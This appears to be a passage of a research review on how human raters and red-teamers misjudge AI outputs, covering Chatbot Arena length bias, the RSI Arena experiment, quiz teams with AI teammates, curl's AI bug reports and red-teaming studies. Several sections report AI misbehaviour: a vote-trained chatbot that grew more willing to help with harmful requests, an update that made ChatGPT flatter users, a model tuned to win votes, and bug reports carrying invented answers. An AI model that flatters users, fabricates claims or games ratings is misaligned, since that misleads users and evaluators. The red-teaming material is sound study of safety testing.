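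The research group that ran the site, LMSYS, introduced a statistical correction for this in 2024. Its ranking already used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group added differences in style. With length alone, the formula is

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × z)

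where β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two chatbots and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. To get z, the researchers divided the difference in length by the combined length and put the result on a standard scale. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The coefficient γ measures how strongly relative length predicts the vote.

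When LMSYS also included headings, lists and bold text, γ for length was 0.249, and the other three were at most 0.031. Under the formula, if two chatbots are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation of z has a 56% chance of winning. This modest advantage can change a close ranking. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The correction has been the site's default since May 2025. The site has also tested corrections for emoji and emotional tone. The company Scale corrects its ranking for loading time, length and formatting.

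Correcting for style can also remove real differences in quality. As LMSYS acknowledges, an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested whether corrected rankings match models' ability better, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site run by the French government. Bold text, length and varied vocabulary all predicted winning. Correcting for these and other features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

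But the corrected ranking didn't agree better with tests of ability. For the 38 models that also had scores on a broad index of capabilities, the correlation with that index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could be chance. These votes can't show whether people like bold text for its own sake or because better answers tend to use it. Testing that would require an experiment that varies the formatting while keeping the content the same.

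Raters don't always favour longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators compared short pieces of role-play using detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The longer piece won only 51% of the time. The criteria may have reduced length bias, but the median difference in length was three tokens, so any such bias would have had little effect anyway.

### Training on the votes

Some developers have optimised models for these votes. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference without making this clear enough. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that private testing and unequal access to data let some companies tune their models to the site.

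*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when developers train directly on votes, using AI agents as the developers. Ten agents each turned the same base model into a chatbot. People compared the chatbots' answers blind, and the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it.

Human ratings of eight of the ten chatbots rose relative to a reference model from NVIDIA, even after a correction for length and formatting. Their scores on ability tests hardly changed, and those changes had no clear relation to the changes in human ratings (ρ = −0.19). The chatbot that gained the most had its median answer grow from 61 to 508 tokens, but another gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

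These gains may be real improvements that the tests don't measure, because a 61-token answer is often too short to be useful. All ten agents also had the extra three days, so the votes may not have caused all of the gains. A vote records which answer somebody preferred, so the experiment can't show whether hidden errors became more common.

One chatbot did get worse in a way voters apparently didn't penalise. Its rating rose by 68 points relative to the reference, while its score for usefully helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions hadn't mentioned safety, and people asking everyday questions would have had little reason to test for it.

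## When do evaluators reject correct answers that look wrong?

Evaluators also reject correct answers. The best evidence comes from a quiz tournament, where players rejected them mostly when they were already confident of another answer. Evaluators may also reject an answer because it looks odd, but very little research has separated this from the other reasons for rejecting it.

Suppose a doctor dismisses an AI system's suggestion of a rare disease, and the suggestion is correct. The doctor could have had any of four reasons:

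- The suggestion was strange, unlike anything a colleague would propose.
- The doctor had already settled on flu.
- The doctor dislikes AI and would have listened to a colleague who said the same thing.
- Most of the system's earlier suggestions had been wrong.

An evaluator may reject a suggestion because the system has a bad record, which is sensible at least until the record improves, or because the suggestion looks strange, which depends on a folk theory of what mistakes look like. Someone who sees only the rejection can't tell which reason was behind it.

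### Quiz players with AI teammates

For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran 24 matches between teams drawn from 23 experienced quiz players. The teams picked their AI teammates from 16 agents, which other people had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of each match, players first agreed on their own answer, so the researchers knew what each team would have said without help. The players then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions to adopt or reject an AI answer.

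The teams used the help well. Their own answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's 59.4%, and their final answers 81.7%.

Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%, but the two percentages have different denominators. Under-reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that a team kept although an AI had offered the right one (39 of 998). Over-reliance is the share of initially right answers that a team changed to a wrong one (11 of 666). Refusing good advice therefore left teams with about three and a half times as many wrong answers as taking bad advice did, a larger ratio than that between the percentages.

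Both rates are probably too low. Their denominators add up to 1,664, more than the number of decisions in the study, and seem to include questions with no good advice to refuse or no bad advice to resist. Elsewhere the paper reports that teams adopted 94.4% of correct AI answers, which would mean they refused 5.6%. When neither AI agreed with a team's correct answer, the team gave it up in 8 of 62 cases.

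Refusals depended heavily on what the team already believed. This is how often teams kept a wrong answer, with the counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Team's view of its own wrong answer | Neither AI agreed with it | One AI agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 13 of 157 (8.3%) | 17 of 21 (81.0%) |
| Unsure | 6 of 810 (0.7%) | 3 of 10 (30.0%) |

When one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). Those 20 cases account for about half of all refusals.

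Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a team usually had good reason to keep its answer when one AI agreed with it. The same data include at least 183 cases in which exactly one AI agreed with the team and the team was right, so keeping the answer was the better choice about six times in seven. The 64.5% figure looks alarming because it leaves out the cases in which keeping the answer was correct.

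The players showed little sign of disliking AI. When they had no answer, or had one they weren't confident in, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. They also got better at choosing between AI teammates that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end.

### Explanations that win trust

Players trusted some explanations for poor reasons. The researchers measured 57 features of the AI teammates' explanations and tested how well each feature alone predicted both whether the AI was right and which of two explanations players chose to follow.

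The best predictor of a right answer was how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy), followed by coherent reasoning (72%). But the best predictor of the players' choice was whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70%), followed by how closely it resembled the question in meaning (66%). Neither of these was a good predictor of whether the answer was right. Only citing specific clues from the question as evidence ranked high as a predictor of both. Players could therefore reject a correct answer with a plainly worded explanation in favor of a wrong one whose explanation contained a quotation.

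The comparison is a little unfair to the players. GPT-4o may have rated explanations highly for understanding and coherence partly because it identified the right answer, which players who needed help with the question couldn't do. The study was also observational, so quotation marks may simply have appeared in explanations that were better in other ways.

### Muting after one absurd answer

In the other part of each match, an AI teammate could answer a question by itself before the quizmaster had finished reading it. After a wrong answer at that stage, the team lost 5 points and could no longer answer the question. Teams could prevent this by muting the AI.

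One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI teammate interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI for the rest of the game. Willy Wonka is a natural guess from a top hat, so the guess may have seemed absurd only after the players heard the correct answer.

Muting was often a good decision. The AI teammates were wrong in 29.4% of these early answers, compared with 20.0% for people, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have without it. Most mutings (73%) came later than the ideal moment. Another 18% came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions in a round of 20, and these teams silenced an AI that would still have earned them points. (Gor and colleagues also say that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early. That can't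 be right, because the early ones could shift the average by only about 1.8 questions.)

Teams that muted an AI still saw its suggestions in the other part of the match. But a team that mutes an AI too early rejects correct answers without seeing them, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

### Move 37

The best-known case of a good answer that looked wrong comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. According to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a mistake, but it proved decisive about a hundred moves later. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, which is a rare numerical measure of how strange a move was.

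The commentators' suspicion was reasonable, because the program also made real mistakes. Lee won the fourth game after playing move 78. A member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto that the program had also given this move about a one in ten thousand chance of being played. In *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016), the professional player Michael Redmond concludes that the move shouldn't have worked but somehow led AlphaGo into a fatal error. AlphaGo made another odd move early in the fifth game, and Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) leaves open whether it was a mistake or a creative idea.

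AlphaGo's Move 37 became famous because it worked, and few people remember the odd moves that were bad. The commentators also had no power to overrule the program. The case shows that experts can mistake a strong move for an error, but not how often they do so or how often they would act on that judgment.

Whether an evaluator should reject strange-looking answers depends on how often the system is right. Suppose that 2% of a system's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones look strange. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, 18 right answers and 40 wrong ones will look strange, so a strange-looking answer has a 31% chance of being right. If the system improves until 990 are right, about 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones will look strange, and the chance rises to 83%. Strangeness is still a warning sign, since other answers are right even more often, but an evaluator who keeps rejecting every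 strange-looking answer will mostly reject right ones. Evaluators don't have to judge by appearance when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof, but nobody could check AlphaGo's move 37 that way during the game.

### Bug reports to curl

The curl project went through such a change in just over a year. curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars and televisions. From 2019 the project paid a bounty to people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has regularly published how many of the reports were genuine:

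| Period | Reports confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|
| 2019 to the end of 2023 | 64 of 415 (15%) |
| First half of 2025 | About 5% |
| Estimate in early 2026 | One in 20 or 30 |
| Spring 2026 | 15–16% |
| One batch from an AI scanner, November 2026 | 5 of 45 (11%) |

Early AI bug reports wasted maintainers' time because they looked good. Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (January 2024) described one that was written in proper English and proposed a fix. He read the code three times and found no flaw, then closed the report after receiving several invented answers to his questions. He also predicted that maintainers would start to dismiss reports that sounded like AI, which he wrote would be unfortunate for people who had used it only to translate their findings.

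In May 2025 Stenberg announced instant bans for anyone who submitted "AI slop" and said that curl had not seen one valid security report made with AI help (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). By July about 20% of submissions were slop, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), and each report took three or four people half an hour or more. At 1.5 working hours per report, curl spent about 30 hours for each genuine flaw when 5% of reports were genuine, compared with 10 hours at the earlier rate of 15%.

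The first counterexample came weeks later, on 11 August 2025, when a Google team reported a real flaw, CVE-2025-9086. Stenberg calls this the first accurate report that seemed to have used AI. In September a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent a list of more than 200 possible problems that he had found mostly with an AI code analyser, and the list led to about 50 fixes.

But most reports submitted for the bounty were still poor. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a talk Stenberg gave in early 2026. He listed the signs he used to recognise AI reports, including excessive politeness, perfect English, capitalised titles, bullet points and great length. He also said that AI tools had found more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. The curl project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026, and its current policy offers no rewards.

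Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the slop had stopped being a problem, although almost every report now used AI. It isn't clear why. Ending the payments may have put off people looking for quick money, but Stenberg's first impression in February was that it had made little difference. AI tools were also improving.

In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in October that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI. They were usually accurate but far too long. According to Stenberg, a maintainer who rejected everything that sounded like AI would have lost nothing up to May 2025. By October 2026, the same maintainer would have rejected nearly every report of a genuine flaw, because accurate reports now sounded like AI too.

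An answer can also be partly correct. In November an Anthropic service sent the curl project 45 reports of claimed security flaws. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) counts 5 real security flaws, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 non-bugs, and 1 report whose advice would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 reports identified a real problem, but an evaluator who counted only security flaws would have called 40 of the 45 wrong. The project had also recently become stricter about what counts as a minor security flaw.

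None of this proves that curl ever rejected a report of a real flaw because it sounded like AI. People on other projects sometimes reject reports without checking them. In July 2026, someone replying on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) dismissed four reports as AI slop. The writer admitted there might be some substance to them, but doubted that anyone would want to spend time finding out, given the inconsistencies in the messages.

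Maintainers can spend less effort on suspected AI reports by making the sender do more work. In ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation recommends closing such a report with a short reply that asks for more justification. Someone with a real flaw to report can still answer.

### Dislike of AI

Some people want to reject AI-made reports whether or not they are accurate. Stenberg says that opponents of AI often urge him to ignore such reports on ethical grounds. He refuses because a real flaw endangers users no matter who or what found it.

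Haverals and Martin's experiment with swapped labels comes closer to measuring dislike alone. But their participants judged literary style, and a reader may reasonably prefer human authors in literature and still accept a correct fact from a machine.

General distrust of chatbots can be mistaken for dislike of a particular answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could look things up, and whether they did depended mainly on their existing views, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

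Yazan and colleagues count constant checking as under-reliance. But a person who checks a right answer and then accepts it has lost only time. This chatbot was wrong half the time, so checking everything was sensible, even if the reason for it was mistaken.

### How little is known about strangeness

Studies of professional advice also leave it unclear whether people reject correct advice because it seems strange. Gor and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which doctors made the opposite mistake, changing correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestions. They also cite a 2025 review that found under-reliance was more common than over-reliance across many kinds of work. Yazan and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which people hesitated to accept predictions from models that were much more accurate than humans, even when the predictions came with explanations. These findings only concern whether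 people took the advice. Forecasting studies also don't seem to measure how surprising the correct advice was.

A few results come closer to showing whether evaluators reject correct answers that look wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux compared bizarre mistakes with understandable ones, so their comparison included no correct answers. Crowdworkers in Hosking's study judged cautious answers more harshly, but those answers differed in content as well as tone.

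The quiz tournament is only weak evidence that strangeness hardly matters. Unsure teams refused the right answer in only 6 of 810 cases when neither AI agreed with them, but a wrong final answer in that part of the match carried no penalty, so a team with no good idea of its own had little reason to refuse even an answer it found ridiculous. Most quiz answers are also just names, which are unlikely to look odd.

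Any other answer looks odd to someone who is sure of their own, so it is hard to tell whether evaluators reject a correct answer because it looks strange or because they already had a different one in mind. An experiment to separate the two would need evaluators who hadn't yet formed a view, and a real penalty for accepting a wrong answer. Researchers could then write each answer, right or wrong, in both an ordinary and an unusual form, give both forms the same label, and tell everyone how often the system is right. If evaluators rejected more of the unusual answers, whether right or wrong, they would be treating strangeness as a sign of error. The extra rejections of right answers would show how often that belief leads them to reject correct work.

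## How do red-teamers' beliefs limit what they find?

A rater judges whatever outputs come up, but a red-teamer chooses what to try, so a failure that nobody imagines goes untested.

To find a failure, a tester has to try the right kind of input, trigger the failure and recognise it. If a tester makes n independent attempts, the chance of finding a given kind of failure at least once is

1 − (1 − q × s × r)^n

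where q is the share of attempts aimed at that kind of failure, s is the chance that such an attempt triggers it, and r is the chance that the tester then recognises it. Suppose s is 5%, r is 80% and the tester makes 500 attempts. A tester who aims 10% of them at the failure has an 87% chance of finding it, and one who aims 1% has an 18% chance. Ten times as many attempts would make up the difference. But if q is zero, no number of attempts will help. A rater's beliefs affect only r, while a red-teamer's beliefs also affect q.

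### Attacks that nobody made

Red-teamers' beliefs about what harmful output looks like may have limited what they found in an early exercise at Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on language models. The interface presented every model as an AI assistant, and the instructions were to "make the AI behave badly" by getting it to say offensive and harmful things. Workers saw a short list of example topics, but no definition of harm.

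The models' training data included Python code, so a worker could have asked for a harmful program, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no such attacks. They had worded the instructions carefully, keeping them open to encourage creativity, and they write that the right balance is unclear.

The workers may never have thought of code, but some may have lacked the knowledge to test it, and others may have taken "say" literally. The researchers may also have missed a few requests involving code. They looked for groups of similar attacks in the whole set, but had people label only about 3% of the attacks by topic.

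Other evidence suggests that the search was narrow. About 50 workers made 80% of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects their ideas. Some reused one sentence pattern with different words, probably because they earned more by finishing tasks quickly. When Anthropic's staff tested the models informally, they found kinds of attack that worked but weren't in the collection.

### What counts as a success

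Testers also have to decide whether they have found anything. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale. Fleiss' kappa among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. If a third of attacks succeed, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agree about 77% of the time, compared with 56% by chance.

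Some of the disagreement may come from lack of knowledge. For example, workers asked for dangerous technical instructions but could not necessarily tell whether the answers would work.

Software now often judges whether an attack succeeded, and it can miss successful attacks too. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two models. The evaluators counted between 1.9% and 7.7% of attacks as successful, depending on the evaluator and the model. A human annotator counted 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 responses that the annotator considered successful attacks. Twenty-three of the missed responses answered requests for misinformation, a category the tool doesn't have.

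These labels came from one person, who could also be wrong. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can judge a piece of code may still accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

### How practitioners form their ideas

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Some interviewees did this work professionally, but most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun.

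The red-teamers learned mainly by trial and error. One described starting with a question such as "would it do this?" and then trying variations for an hour or two. From each result, a red-teamer can guess what the model might do next. Vafa and colleagues call this kind of guess the human generalization function. But developers kept updating the models, so a prompt that worked one day could fail the next.

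Inie and colleagues call this an "alchemist mindset" because people mixed things together without knowing why they worked. One interviewee liked to call prompts "spells" and models "demons" as a reminder not to trust their own explanations too much.

The interviewees' most common metaphor was a fortress with safeguards to get around. This fits failures that a safeguard is supposed to prevent better than it fits a wrong answer to an innocent question, where the person asking isn't trying to get around anything. Still, several interviewees worried about misinformation, so the metaphor didn't stop them from thinking of other failures. The interviews can't show whether it affected what they tried.

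Many of the interviewees' ideas came from other people. One interviewee estimated that the community had about a dozen active people on Twitter, who picked up and varied one another's ideas. Even a professional team that had begun with an academic framework went back to trying what Twitter users were trying. Sharing ideas spreads discoveries quickly, but people who start from the same examples may leave the same areas untested. The researchers found interviewees through online discussions and personal recommendations, so they may have missed people who worked alone.

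Most interviewees kept no systematic record of their prompts or the results, although many thought they should. Without a record of failed attempts, a team can't tell whether an area is safe or whether nobody has tested it.

### Testers' backgrounds

A tester's background seems to affect which failures they recognise. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, each an attempt to make it break a particular rule. When the target was hate speech or stereotypes about a demographic group, half of the testers belonged to that group, and they were about as successful as the other half.

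Group membership made more difference among the people who judged the conversations. Members of the targeted group found hate speech in 50% of the relevant conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes.

But the instructions told every tester which rule and which group to target, so the experiment couldn't show whether people from different backgrounds would have thought of different tests.

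In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group often stereotyped as less able. The participants used their own experiences of discrimination to create tests, though some found the work stressful. Kim and colleagues argue that outsiders may overlook this bias because it looks like a fair judgement of merit. That is plausible, but no outsiders took part, so the study can't show what they would have missed.

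### Does a list of harms widen the search or narrow it?

A list can lead testers to try things they wouldn't have thought of, but it can also lead them to stop when they reach the end of it.

Weidinger and colleagues compared their own conversations, which followed detailed instructions, with two collections from testers who had more freedom. One was the Anthropic collection, and the other came from an event at DEF CON, a hacker conference. They added conversations that ordinary users of a chatbot had flagged as undesirable, then had software sort samples from all four sources into 20 groups by topic. These shares are worked out from the published counts:

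| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Software and image analysis | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Each source's three largest groups together | 52% | 43% | 56% | 55% |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't lead to broader coverage than detailed ones. The counts support this only in part, because the Anthropic collection was about as concentrated as STAR, but the DEF CON collection was more spread out. STAR's detailed instructions did direct testers' attention, since its most common topics were ones the instructions had named. However, the collections also differed in their testers, models and dates, so the instructions may not explain all the differences in coverage.

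None of the three red-teaming collections looked much like the problems users flagged. Only 12 of their 11,626 conversations fell into the group about software and image analysis, which fits the absence of code attacks at Anthropic. But not all of this gap is missed harm, because STAR's testers couldn't upload files and users may flag answers that are merely unhelpful.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, changed only the instructions. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers, including Anthropic's, and rewrote them to name a harm broadly, more narrowly or very specifically. A language model then followed each version to attack five models, including a copy of itself, 22,500 times in all. This is how often the attacks succeeded:

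| Type of harm | Broad | Narrower | Very specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More specific instructions lowered the attacks' success rate for two types of harm but not for the third. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples (21.7% vs. 14.4%) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% vs. 18.7%). The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because it comes from only five original texts, which differed in many other ways.

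Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise's coverage of risks is largely a design decision, but their experiment doesn't measure coverage. An attacker who triggers the same failure 20 times has a higher success rate than one who finds ten different failures in the same number of attempts, but learns less about the system. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported a success rate and only 11 measured the variety of attacks, so few would have detected this difference.

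In the same review, 53 papers reused an existing classification of harms, 4 proposed a new one and 19 used none. If a widely used list omits a harm, many teams may miss it. Lists can also come from outside the research. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) tested models against the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

Testers can also miss a failure they have already imagined if nobody makes it part of the test. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that staff had been discussing this risk for some time. But the company hadn't told its hands-on testers to look for it and had no specific test for it before release. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

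Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI released the update anyway because other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it, then began withdrawing it three days later. The testers noticed something that wasn't on their list, but the company gave their impressions too little weight.

A list therefore seems most useful as a minimum. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list with open-ended search, partly because reviewers often had to label attacks "Other". None of these studies tested whether the combination finds more kinds of failure than either method alone.

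### People and automated attackers

Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated approaches had higher success rates than manual ones on most of the challenges that both attempted. They did especially well on tasks that required systematic exploration, though people sometimes did better when a task needed creative reasoning.

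Such comparisons are hard to interpret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that human competitors range from experts to beginners, so an average can understate how well the best of them do. Success per attempt can also understate what automation achieves, because a program that succeeds less often may still find more failures in less time by making many more attempts.

The challenges also set the goal in advance, so they don't test who is better at imagining a new kind of failure. In the formula above, automation mainly raises n, the number of attempts. More attempts help find failures that testers rarely try to trigger, but not those that neither the program nor its instructions cover. People still write those instructions, as Feffer and colleagues emphasise, so an automated search can miss the same failures those people overlook.

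### An experiment on testers' beliefs

Few experiments have directly studied testers' beliefs. Feffer and colleagues used simulations without human testers, and they present their work as a reason to run such experiments, not as a substitute for them.

A suitable experiment would use a chatbot in which researchers had planted several failures, such as insulting users, writing insecure code and politely agreeing with false claims. The researchers would tell a random half of the testers that the chatbot had learned from computer code, and the other half that it had learned from conversations. Both statements would be true. They would also give a random half of each group a list of harms that left out one of the planted failures. All testers would get the same amount of time and the same fixed pay.

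The researchers would record every attempt. Afterwards, all the testers would judge the same set of conversations, some of them harmless, to show which failures they could recognise when they didn't have to trigger them. The possible results would point to different problems:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Testers who hear about code test it more often and find more insecure code | Beliefs had limited the search |
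| They test it more often but don't trigger the failure | They lack skill or time |
| They trigger the failure but don't report it | They don't recognise it |
| Testers with the list find more of the listed failures | The list widens the search |
| Testers with the list make fewer attempts at the omitted failure | The list narrows the search |

The last two results could occur together, and the researchers would then have to weigh the failures gained against those lost.

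Asking testers what they expect and comparing their results wouldn't be enough to show that expectations affect what they find, because people who expect coding failures may be better programmers. The questions could also give testers new ideas, so researchers should ask only some testers. The study would need several hundred people, no matter how many attacks each one made, because a few very active testers could otherwise determine the result, as about 50 people could have in the Anthropic exercise.

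## What helps evaluators judge content instead of appearance?

Evaluators do best when a remedy makes the content itself easier to check, for example by showing them the passage an answer relies on. Remedies that only make them more suspicious, or that give them an AI's verdict, often reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

### Warnings

A warning can make an evaluator think an answer is more likely to be wrong, so checking it seems more worthwhile. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 18 GPT-3.5 answers to each of 419 people in the US. A third of the answers were true, a third contained small fabrications and a third contained large ones. For a question whose true answer was white, the small fabrication was a "pale violet hue" and the large one was neon green, with the claim that the world's space agencies kept this secret. About half of the participants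 saw a label on every answer saying that it might contain inaccurate information.

With the label, participants rated 31.8% of the small fabrications and 57.4% of the large ones as inaccurate, compared with 25.3% and 48.4% without it. Ratings of true answers hardly changed (4.00 and 3.98 out of 5), so the label seems to have made people slightly better at telling true from false, not just more suspicious. But they still missed most of the small fabrications, and the label had no reliable effect on how often they clicked "like" on false answers. Two thirds of the answers were false, far more than in ordinary use. The study also took only about 15 minutes, and people who see the same label for months may stop noticing it.

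Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in another study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, American respondents disliked general warnings and responded better to guidance on checking results. But someone has to find out where a system fails and update the description with every new version, or people will be left with outdated beliefs about the system.

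### Counting misses and false alarms together

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave their own answers first, as Gor's quiz players did, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The LSAT advice was right half the time.

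One group saw plain advice. The other groups saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the model's least certain words highlighted, or reasoning that left out the final answer. These are the LSAT results for cases in which the advice differed from a participant's first answer:

| Form of advice | Followed wrong advice | Refused right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
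| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 42% |

All three remedies reduced over-reliance here. But people who saw highlighting or had to work out the answer also rejected more correct advice, though those increases could be chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of correct advice followed to wrong advice followed, and it didn't do so for the jars. Bo and colleagues tested that ratio 12 times across remedies, tasks and definitions of reliance, so a single result with p = 0.04 could easily be chance.

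In the jar task, people who had to finish the calculation themselves moved more than halfway towards the advice 45% of the time, whether the advice was good or bad. They had become more cautious but couldn't tell good advice from bad.

An evaluator who rejects everything never misses an error, so a fall in misses alone can't show that a remedy works. Suppose raters who judge 1,000 answers make mistakes at the LSAT rates, and the highlighting serves as their warning:

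| Wrong answers among the 1,000 | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 280 → 190 | 170 → 240 |
| 100 | 56 → 38 | 306 → 432 |

When half of the answers are wrong, as in the experiment, the warning prevents 90 misses and adds 70 false alarms. When only a tenth are wrong, it prevents 18 misses and adds 126 false alarms, or seven for each miss prevented. The warning is then worth using only if a miss does more than seven times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true when screening answers for dangerous medical advice, but probably not when rating restaurant suggestions.

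The ratio of acceptance rates can also be misleading. An evaluator who accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones has a favorable ratio of five to one, but rejects 90% of the right answers. Researchers therefore need to report both error rates.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources make it cheaper to check an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first had 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. They looked for sources, and they took contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable. The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, whose analysis they had registered in advance. A fictional assistant called Theta answered eight difficult factual questions for each person, half of them wrongly. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, and some with both:

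| Answer came with | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. But participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time when links were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

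The best format depends on how often the AI is right. When half of Theta's answers were wrong, people were most accurate with links alone (52.6%, versus 51.5% with both). If Theta were right 90% of the time, people who behaved the same way would be right 74% of the time with both and 69% with links alone.

Kim and colleagues used real, relevant sources. Irrelevant or invented sources could do harm because the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* rewarded long lists of references even when the links didn't work.

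Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. So contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but people still accepted most of them. There were only three such explanations, so something else about those questions may also have made a difference. Software could point out contradictions, but that wouldn't catch false answers whose explanations are consistent.

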